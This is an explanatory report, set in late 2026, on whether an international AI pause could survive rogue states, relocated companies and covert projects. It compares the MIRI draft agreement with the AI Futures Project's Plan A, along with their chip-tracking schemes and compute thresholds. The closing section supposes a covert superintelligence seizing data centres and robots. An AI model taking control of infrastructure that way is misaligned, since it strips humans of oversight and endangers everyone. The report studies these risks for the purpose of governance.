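# Can an international AI pause hold against rogue states and non-state groups as AI becomes cheaper to build?

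## What a pause agreement would limit, and who could stay outside it

An international pause agreement would halt or cap the development of more capable general AI, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. None exists yet, but several groups of researchers have written drafts, mainly because they fear that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. ASI means AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks.

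The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards artificial superintelligence as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would forbid large training runs and restrict research into better training methods. People could keep using the AI systems they already have. The halt might last decades.

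An agreement like this binds only its members. An outsider is a state that has not joined, or a company or group beyond any member state's effective control. Members can also cheat, so the drafts address covert projects, meaning AI development that an outsider or a member state hides from the inspectors.

### Why the drafts regulate chips

Building a capable AI system takes training methods, data and compute, which is the processing power that trains or runs the system. Methods and data are information, so anyone who has a paper, code repository or data set can copy it and send it abroad in minutes, and no inspector can count the copies. But compute requires physical chips that have to be manufactured, shipped, powered and cooled, and the most capable systems need thousands of them.

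Very few firms can make AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, lists the bottlenecks. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that follows. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A coalition that includes these firms' governments could, in principle, track every new chip from the factory to the building where it is used.

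Compute is a rough proxy for danger. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) chose it over testing models for dangerous abilities because such tests miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but compute can be counted before training, when nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities.

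Algorithmic progress weakens the proxy, because better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect this to make any fixed limit out of date soon, and suggest that an expert panel keep lowering the limit. Scher and colleagues want to restrict the research itself. They think interviews, whistleblowers and other means could enforce this, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research.

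### From chips to FLOP

The drafts state most of their limits in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a chip, and the size of a training run is measured by the total FLOP it uses. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip or data centre works. Because chips differ in speed, the drafts often count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing speed. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute, or the number of chips in one place, above which an agreement forbids or monitors activity.

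Chips and FLOP are connected by a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. Chips in a large cluster fall short of their top speed because they spend part of their time waiting for one another. If utilisation is 40%, 16 H100s deliver 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and would take about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand H100s deliver 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and would finish the same run in about three days.

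These figures depend on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format that the H100 handles about twice as fast, so they get two years for the sixteen chips instead of five. Either way, a cap on cluster size slows a forbidden run but doesn't make it impossible. The delay gives others time to notice and the violator time to give up.

Four drafts set thresholds, including *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025). The figures below come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. The conversions to H100s are this report's and assume 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip.

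| Draft | Prohibits training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Limits on computing speed in one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none set | none set |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP (monitored) | monitored above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licensed) | licensed above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about 100 H100s), prohibited above 10¹⁹ (about 10,000) |
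| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licensed) | licensed above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s), prohibited above 10²⁰ (about 100,000) |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less certain than it looks. Their paper gives 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap, who co-wrote both papers, classes the ceiling as a prohibition, which fits the paper's stated aim of preventing training runs above a critical size.

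The compute thresholds for prohibited training differ by a factor of a thousand. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP and about seven hours to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set their threshold below what developers had already used, to leave a margin for error and for algorithmic progress. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of that year. With a threshold this low, inspectors have to track very small clusters. A single Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a server the size of a cabinet, exceeds the 16-chip limit.

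The limits on speed affect breakout time, the time a determined violator would need to get from what the agreement permits, or from what is already available, to dangerous AI. Both drafts forbid the same total, 10²⁷ FLOP, but a member that left the agreement with the largest lawful cluster would need about eight years to reach it under the Miotti draft and less than ten months under Aguirre's.

None of the legal limits in the table marks the point where AI becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training that would take. To build dangerous AI, an outsider would have to reach that unknown scale rather than the legal limit.

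An outsider can also build on existing models. It can take an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and train it further. No treaty can recall the copies already on thousands of hard drives. An outsider can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because existing models can be built on in these ways, Scher and colleagues add a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that predate the agreement. By the formula above, sixteen H100s would reach that cap in about six months.

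### Who the outsiders could be

Who could try to build AI outside the agreement depends partly on money. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that rate, 10,000 would cost roughly $300 million and 100,000 about $3 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. Outsiders also differ in resources other than money.

A compute-poor state such as North Korea or Iran has few advanced chips and no easy way to buy more. But it has territory it can close to inspectors, an intelligence service, and the ability to keep people working on one project for years. Both countries have challenged an inspection regime before. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors uncovered undeclared enrichment facilities in Iran in the early 2000s, and that North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

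A richer state that declines to join could afford the chips and may already have large data centres when the agreement starts, so it could move sooner than any other outsider. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States and China stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up with them in a couple of years. They expect few such states to stay out, because a coalition led by the United States and China could offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, and could sanction states that don't join. But they concede that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

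A company that relocates brings staff who have trained large models, their code, and possibly the models themselves, all of which a compute-poor state lacks. It needs a government willing to shelter it and access to chips, either on site or over a network. A skilled company in a state that refuses to join the pause is a greater risk to the agreement than either alone.

A private group or criminal network has no territory, so police can raid it wherever they find it. With a few million dollars, it could buy perhaps 100 to 200 chips. It might also rent computing power under a false name or steal a model. With 2025 methods, such a group would still be far from the frontier, and it would become a threat only if the computing power required fell much further. But these groups are the most numerous of those who could stay outside an agreement, and the hardest to deter with sanctions.

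A member state running a covert project should be considered alongside the outsiders. It could have more chips and skilled people than any outsider listed here, and it would be hiding them from inspectors it had agreed to admit.

### The claim that a pause expires

The argument that outsiders put an end date on any pause has three premises.

1. The compute needed for dangerous AI keeps falling, even while a pause is in force. The historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite is a factor of three a year. The question here is how fast the requirement falls, and how much of the fall a pause would prevent.
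2. Access to AI chips spreads to more states, companies and groups, a process called compute diffusion. Trained models spread as well. The question is how quickly both reach actors outside the leading powers, and whether export controls slow them down.
3. Small projects escape detection, or nobody stops them after finding them. This raises two questions: how small a project inspectors and intelligence agencies can find, and whether governments can and will shut down one that they have found.

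If all three hold, an outsider will eventually be able to build what the members have agreed not to build, and the pause will no longer be effective, even if it is still formally in force.

Falling compute requirements and the spread of chips can partly substitute for each other. If requirements fall far enough, the chips already in private hands will suffice. But requirements may fall by different amounts for small projects and for those at the frontier. Researchers measure a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match it. For some methods, called scale-dependent improvements, this gain grows with the size of the training run, so an outsider with a few hundred chips would benefit less from these methods than a large laboratory does.

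The third premise is that a state may either run its project openly and dare others to act, or try to escape detection. Good detection achieves nothing in the first case. For the second, Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point", which is the project size below which a given enforcement measure stops working. Of the tasks they examine, they expect finding hidden chips to fail first as projects shrink.

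The conclusion also leaves open how long a pause could last, which is what most of the disagreement is about. A pause that lasts thirty years might achieve everything it was meant to, while one that lasts two might do little except give the lead to whoever ignored it. Some think the countries that control the chip supply can maintain a pause for as long as they choose. Others think those countries can maintain it only for a limited time, and a third group thinks outsiders would defeat it.

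### Pause politics in late 2026

Heads of the leading AI companies now support slowing down, but governments have agreed on much less. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that AI was advancing too quickly for researchers to keep building it safely. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) described this as startling among rivals who rarely agree on anything.

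They endorsed much less than a pause agreement. Mint's *Viral* points out that Amodei asked for slower progress, not a full stop or a moratorium on training. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches what he calls critical levels could cut the risk substantially. Hassabis has proposed a standards body that might eventually coordinate a slowdown. None of these proposals would bind a company or state that preferred to continue.

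On 18 September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to slow down, reducing the value of what subscribers pay for. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks; Altman replied that the work need not wait for one. A pause that governments imposed by law would be easier to defend against such a suit, since the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal among themselves.

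The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, are discussing warnings and testing. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 September and set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. They also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that before the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should also let the two sides compare ways of testing advanced models before release. After Shenzhen, Bessent announced an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US,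 China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains it.

These understandings do not cap training. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but he also said that both he and Xi want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence. The administration tightened its controls on chip exports in the week of the Shenzhen meeting and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. A pause would depend on controls like these, but Washington is already using them against China, whose cooperation a pause would need.

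## The case that countries controlling the chip supply can hold a pause

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to run chip controls together and apply them to everyone else. They argue that a coalition can stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence if it supervises nearly all AI chips and halts research that would let developers use fewer of them. In November 2025 they called their draft agreement technically sufficient to do this if governments adopted it at once, and they repeated the claim in the July 2026 conference version. All four are on the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

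### Two governments at the centre

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The plan therefore needs both the United States and China, and it gives them control. An Executive Council, which at first has only these two members, sets policy and acts by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body coordinates inspections, keeps the register of chips and proposes changes to the limits. The head of this body can change a compute threshold or the boundary of banned research immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

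An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that ASI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. That version would have created a new international agency under a fifteen-member council that took most decisions by majority vote. The November draft leaves most of the checking to American and Chinese intelligence services, on the assumption that each government will insist on its own analysis. It also requires consensus on the Council for a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. Either country could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory, which the earlier version did not allow.

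The coalition would need Taiwan too, since TSMC makes most AI chips there. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, which would avoid the question of whether Taiwan is a state.

To explain why two rival governments might agree to this plan, MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares it to wartime alliances between enemies. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union against Hitler, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. The comparison works only if leaders come to see ASI as an equally serious danger, and Scher and colleagues say that neither government did in mid-2025. The essay also observes that coalitions last only as long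 as the threat. Unlike an invading army, which stays visible while the alliance fights it, ASI would remain hypothetical under a successful halt, perhaps for decades, and members might start to doubt that they had ever needed the agreement.

### Finding the chips and watching them

Members would have 120 days to locate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

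Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth searching for even though new production will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, whatever their share of the world's total. They doubt that a voluntary register would work, because each government would suspect the other of holding some back. They would instead have the authorities go through sales records, electricity use and satellite images, interview the people who build and cool data centres, run sting operations against smugglers, and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

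The search starts with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could complete a forbidden training run soonest. The table gives the paper's timetable. The training times assume 50% utilisation and the H100's faster, less precise number format.

| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Authorities have found all such clusters by | Time to 10²² FLOP (needs approval) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (forbidden) |
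|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | day 1 | 2 minutes | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | day 1 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | day 10 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | day 100 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 16 | year 2 | 1 week | 2 years |
| 1 | never | 4 months | 32 years |

This timetable conflicts with the draft's deadline. The legal text gives members 120 days for all clusters above sixteen chips, but the estimate in the appendix is two years for the smallest ones. Someone hiding just under 100 chips could finish several forbidden runs in those two years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would not itself be dangerous with 2025 methods, since developers had already exceeded that amount dozens of times, but it would show that the limit could still be broken.

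New chips are easier to deal with because inspectors can follow them from the few factories that make them to a declared site. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Council could cap yearly output to prevent stockpiling. Members could sell chips to one another fairly freely, but selling chip-making equipment would need the Council's consensus. The rule for equipment is stricter because a country could join, build up its own industry and then leave, and a factory keeps producing chips, while the chips themselves are useful for only a few years.

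Inspectors at the declared sites would have to establish that nobody was training a forbidden model. They could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also require slow cables between chips. With 2025 methods, chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one, so a site with slow cables could run models but hardly train them. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

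Checking what a finished model is being used for is much harder. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this mattered less because existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research by much, but that judgement is now more than a year old. By their reasoning, once AI can automate a substantial part of AI development, an agreement has to control running models as well as training them, and the measures become more invasive.

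### Why sixteen chips

The limit applies to chips that are housed together, share a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work on the same job over a network. A cluster split between two buildings therefore still counts as one cluster if its halves work on the same job.

The cap of sixteen H100s makes a prohibited run on unmonitored chips impractically slow without affecting most people. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement says sixteen H100s are about the size of a well-funded university laboratory's cluster, and one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce, because Scher and colleagues expect even clusters below 100 chips to be difficult to find. They acknowledge that the limit may have to fall to eight, which Yudkowsky and Soares call clearly safe.

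All this assumes that dangerous AI takes far more compute than sixteen chips can supply. A reader commenting on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds thought that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough to build ASI. A single H100 could do that much computation in little more than a day. The reader concluded that a ban would then be very impractical to enforce, and that policy should not depend on one. If 10²⁰ FLOP is enough, no cap on clusters can help. MIRI's plan is to stop researchers from finding methods that efficient.

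### Why the plan bans research too

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for not relying on a compute cap alone. The simplest is that if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the historical rate they cite, inspectors have to look for clusters a third of the size every year to prevent the same thing. Ignoring limits on memory, a job that once took sixteen H100s would take a single H100 after about two and a half years, and a typical home computer after three and a half to five. They think sixteen H100s are probably harmless at present, so home computers would not become dangerous at that point, but the compute needed would keep falling. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. A companion page to the book, *Why a research ban?*, adds that such controls would become onerous and also fail sooner.

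Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Members could lower their thresholds in response to a steady decline in compute requirements, but a jump might give them no warning.

The third danger is an alternative to deep learning, the training of large neural networks on which current AI depends. Such an alternative might need far less compute, and the authors admit that the agreement would not be robust to its success. They also admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might be enough to develop one, and that intelligence services could miss such a small effort. The research ban is therefore hardest to enforce when chip limits are least useful.

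The draft restricts research on better training methods for general AI, on training spread over many small or distant sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. Officials would decide which of this research may continue under supervision and which must stop. Training runs large enough to need approval could use only techniques from an official list, so an unfamiliar technique in the code would be evidence of forbidden research.

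Each member would enforce the ban with domestic penalties, while the United States and China would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could keep track of that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge, so the scheme depends on most of them remaining unable to do the dangerous work. Scher and colleagues also propose paying researchers to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center did for Soviet nuclear scientists from 1994.

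Because the two bans cover research and training, a covert project would have to conceal both its research and its final training run, which gives members two chances to find it. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a durable halt must cover data as well as compute and algorithms, so that gains in one do not offset limits on another. MIRI describes the paper as early work on how governments could check compliance, so this part of the plan is much less developed than chip tracking.

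### States that stay outside

In an essay published after the draft, MIRI argues that countries that refuse to join would cause trouble well before they came close to building ASI. Members would have to pay to monitor them, and could secretly move research there. Companies in member states would complain about competitors that ignored the rules. If one outsider seemed close to success, members with their own chips might abandon the agreement and race to build ASI themselves.

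MIRI's first answer is to make joining worthwhile. Members could own AI chips and use them under supervision. Poorer members would get technical help, a share in the coalition's computing clusters, and relief from monitoring costs, most of which the large economies would pay. A country outside the coalition would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. It would also need permission to import other advanced chips, which the draft defines broadly enough to include the processors in phones and laptops. Members could also refuse to import its AI services. By default, members could still rent cloud computing to outsiders, because they would monitor the chips involved, but the draft suggests that they could ban such rentals and block access to AI models as well.

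These terms should most influence countries that already own many advanced chips, since most of these countries depend heavily on the United States, China or both for trade and technology. A country like North Korea, already under heavy sanctions, has less to lose.

Members would also have to ban their citizens and companies from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing forbidden research anywhere in the world. If a company in one country employed someone in a second to operate chips in a third, all three governments would have a duty to stop it. Researchers who moved to a non-member country to continue forbidden work would risk arrest, and MIRI wants governments to discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to such countries at all. Even a few defectors could matter a great deal, because so few people know how to train frontier models.

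MIRI also expects that an outsider could not replace its existing chips, which would lose their value as they broke down or became obsolete. This may take longer than the essay implies, because chips become obsolete when better ones appear, and the agreement would stop its members from designing better ones. The outsider would then lose chips mainly through breakdowns.

If a state or group pursued ASI anyway, members could take what the draft calls protective actions. They would normally start with sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could then move to cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on its hardware. Any member could act on credible evidence without asking the Council first, and in an emergency it could skip the early steps. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when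 it would stop, and it could not use the operation to annex territory or change a government. The Council would review the action afterwards, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues spell out the threat because they think it deters better when everyone knows its terms. *The Coalition* is less confident in deterrence, since some developers may expect ASI to bring them unlimited wealth and power, so the coalition would have to make those developers' projects impossible. The same threat applies to a member that leaves. It must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it remains a legitimate target if it then pursues ASI.

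### Surveillance and the suppression of science

An agreement that centralises AI computing and tracks researchers gives governments tools they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this, but think the present course is worse. If a company built an ASI that obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control it, with little public oversight and perhaps no way for anyone to remove them. A halt would give societies time to build institutions first. Scher and colleagues add that governments already conduct surveillance and inspect nuclear sites, and that narrow powers, transparency and multilateral control could make abuse less likely.

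The comparison persuades only people who expect ASI fairly soon, because for anyone else the surveillance is certain and the benefit is remote. It also assumes that a small group could rule through an ASI, which is hard to reconcile with the main fear behind the proposal, that nobody could control an ASI built in the near future. And the safeguards would have to work in countries such as China, where courts and newspapers cannot restrain the security services. The research ban does help limit the surveillance if it succeeds, since governments then need to watch some thousands of specialists and a limited number of buildings, whereas they may eventually want to inspect private computers if methods keep improving.

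Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that it is necessary in this case. They try to keep the restrictions narrow by explicitly permitting work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and other specific applications. They also point to precedents, as does *Restricting Dangerous Research*, a review of past limits on cryptographic, nuclear, chemical and biological work. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen produced it. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California voluntarily ruled out certain experiments with recombinant DNA.

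Precedents prove that governments can adopt such measures, but not that the measures work, as the paper acknowledges. The US Supreme Court also hasn't decided whether the nuclear secrecy rule is compatible with free speech. The government dropped its best-known case, against *The Progressive* in 1979, before the Court could rule. The boundary would also be harder to draw in AI, since a technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one. The draft leaves such decisions to officials. According to the paper, the ban would have little effect on other fields but would be "somewhat broad within AI".

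### How the plan could fail

MIRI admits that an outsider could eventually get around the chip controls by developing its own better methods and hardware. In the extreme case this would cancel the coalition's advantage, though MIRI thinks a state with little compute would need many years. If its methods became three times as efficient each year, a project with 100 chips would take a little over six years to match what 100,000 chips could do with the methods available at the start. An isolated state would probably progress more slowly, because it would have fewer researchers and less compute for testing their ideas.

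Delay makes the problem worse because chips spread and methods improve in the meantime. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that governments probably did not have large secret AI facilities yet, but might build them once they understood the stakes. They claimed the plan would be sufficient for a halt that began immediately, and warned that further progress could undermine it.

The proposal also takes a deliberate risk by letting existing chips survive. A member with large monitored data centres could expel the inspectors and begin training, leaving the others little time to respond. If the coalition destroyed existing chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The proposal rejects this option because people would lose the use of safe AI systems, and out of optimism that monitoring, backed by governments willing to act, would be enough.

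Even so, they say it is hard to predict how well the enforcement would work, and that a country outside the agreement or a covert project inside it might defeat the halt. Leaders could then end up weighing the risk that someone else's hidden project will succeed against the risk of ending the agreement and building ASI themselves.

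## The case that a pause can be held only for a limited time

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, doubts that any agreement would survive that long, and has designed one to achieve its purpose before enforcement fails. The group's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China slow AI down together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends this policy, which it calls Plan A, but puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20%. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it.

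Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives three main reasons for a time limit in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). First, treaties decay. The START agreements on nuclear arms lasted a few decades before they lapsed in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. Second, any chips a government has hidden keep working throughout the pause. Third, chips and methods improve, so AI that now takes a data centre the size of a city may one day take only the hardware of a university department. After that, no agreement between governments that distrust each other could hold, because anyone could hide a few machines. Alexander thinks stopping this trend completely might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown. He would rather get what he wants from the agreement within a decade or two.

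### What Plan A would do with the time

The two governments would declare where their chips are, move them into data centres that each side can inspect, and send all new chips to such sites. In the scenario, development stops for about six months in 2029 while inspectors install their equipment. Development then resumes under a ceiling on AI abilities that both countries raise together. It stops again in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. Very large numbers of these systems then work on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. If they haven't solved alignment by 2040, the second halt can continue.

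Plan A is therefore a moving cap with two complete halts. It is meant mainly to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and each generation builds the next one faster.

During the slowdown, most progress would come from adding chips, and regulators would hold back new methods. The authors chose this partly because covert projects could copy a new method much more easily than they could obtain chips. Companies would also have to publish the research from their training centres so that outside experts and rival governments could spot dangerous work. The authors accept that covert projects would read it too, so they want regulators to favour improvements that are hard to copy, including those that help only in very large training runs.

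Regulators may not be able to control the spread of techniques that improve AI models. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a data set that makes its model subtly smarter. In this scenario, American officials take months to raise the matter, and by then rivals have copied the technique and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it. The commenter expected rules on such techniques to slow progress by no more than a factor of two, and had more faith in controls on chips and factories.

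### What a covert project could do

The scenario has a side branch in which the Chinese Communist Party runs a covert project beneath a hydroelectric power station, using smuggled chips. The authors chose a strong violator, so an agreement that holds against China should hold against smaller states and private groups too, until ordinary hardware is enough. The branch and the supplement behind it rest on these assumptions:

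| Quantity | Assumption |
|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips at the start of 2029 | about 200 million H100-equivalents, half of them used for AI research and development |
| Share of the world's AI compute that China could divert in the year before the deal without giving the US clear evidence | 0.1 to 1.4% (80% confidence) |
| Median estimate of the diverted chips, before allowing for later detection | 1.5 million H100-equivalents |
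| Chips in the covert project in the side branch | about 500,000 H100-equivalents |
| Time the covert project needs to reach superintelligence | more than ten years |

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, that about 99% of useful compute would be in large data centres that the owners could declare. Alexander says inspectors could track 98.5% of China's chips, but the supplement's percentages are shares of the whole world's compute, of which China owns only a small part. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson puts China's share at 8% before the deal. By that figure, 1.5 million hidden chips would be about 9% of China's stock, so American inspectors would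 miss a much larger share of China's compute than the 1.5% that Alexander's figure implies.

Half a million chips is a plausible amount to hide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Those chips went to many buyers, and a project would still have to gather them in one network and power them. But smugglers had already got them past American controls, and Plan A's inspectors would have to find them.

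The branch implies that the covert project would reach superintelligence in about 2044. One reader asked why it should need more than ten years for something the leading companies had been about to do in one. The authors' answer is that progress depends heavily on compute, and the project has so little of it. Forethought reports their rule of thumb that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. This allows a rough check:

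slowdown = 5 raised to the power log₁₀(leading developer's chips ÷ covert project's chips)

Suppose that, without a deal, the leading developer would have used 25 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's research compute. A covert project with 500,000 would have a fiftieth as much, and would take about fifteen years to do one year of that developer's work. A project with 1.5 million would take about seven. Copying methods from the monitored projects would shorten both times. The estimate of more than a decade therefore depends on inspectors finding most of the compute China tries to divert, or on China diverting less than it could.

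How long a pause can hold also depends on when it starts. The authors say covert projects would worry them much more if AI were already doing most AI research by then, because a covert project could take those systems with it. In the scenario, the deal begins in 2029, a year before that point, but Kokotajlo's own median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it, partly because negotiations could take too long.

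The AI Futures Project says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it is still substantially uncertain. But it expects detection to improve, and thinks that by 2040 lie detectors and better monitoring of data centres could make governments very confident that no covert project exists.

### Why the authors want to keep moving

If the monitored projects stopped advancing, a hidden one would eventually overtake them. Under Plan A, governments could adjust the speed of the monitored projects to stay ahead of any covert rival. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that governments should still slow the monitored projects considerably, because the covert project would probably be stealing much of its progress from them. If governments managed the pace well, a hidden laboratory that built human-level AI would gain little from it, because everyone else would already have such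 systems.

Nobody can measure the progress of a project they haven't found, so governments would have to guess at the right pace. Companies that wanted to go faster would have a reason to exaggerate the hidden threat.

Kokotajlo also argues that people who fear small projects should fear the present race even more. If a covert cluster of 100,000 chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the large companies, with far more compute, could get there in months. This is a good reason to want some agreement, but it doesn't help much in choosing between Plan A and a full halt. If small clusters were that powerful, monitored projects could stay ahead only by moving at the speed the agreement is supposed to prevent.

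### The danger of abundant chips and robots

By the mid-2030s in the scenario, AI and robots do most of the work in a much larger economy. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion thought this made covert projects more dangerous, and proposed dismantling the chip industry instead, which Scher and colleagues reject. Governments would destroy chips, factories and the machines that print circuits, and disperse the teams that know how to build those machines. If the agreement then collapsed, the participant expected that rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years.

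One of the scenario's authors replied that 100,000 hidden chips might give a covert project a large advantage in such a world, though they would give it little advantage under Plan A. By 2040 the project might have made its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, while everyone else was still negotiating how to restart.

The participant answered that most chips probably fail after about five years, and the project could not replace them. A hidden superintelligence would also have to build robots, factories and drones, which other countries would notice and bomb, unless it could invent a weapon that needs no industry. Under Plan A, the robots, factories and drones already exist, so a covert AI that overtook the others could work out how to seize a few per cent of the world's enormous data centres and connect itself to the robots.

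Both sides are partly right, because Plan A makes it harder for a covert project to get ahead but leaves far more for it to take over if it does. Dismantling the industry leaves a covert project without competition, so it is the better choice only if someone finds the project or it runs out of working chips before it succeeds.

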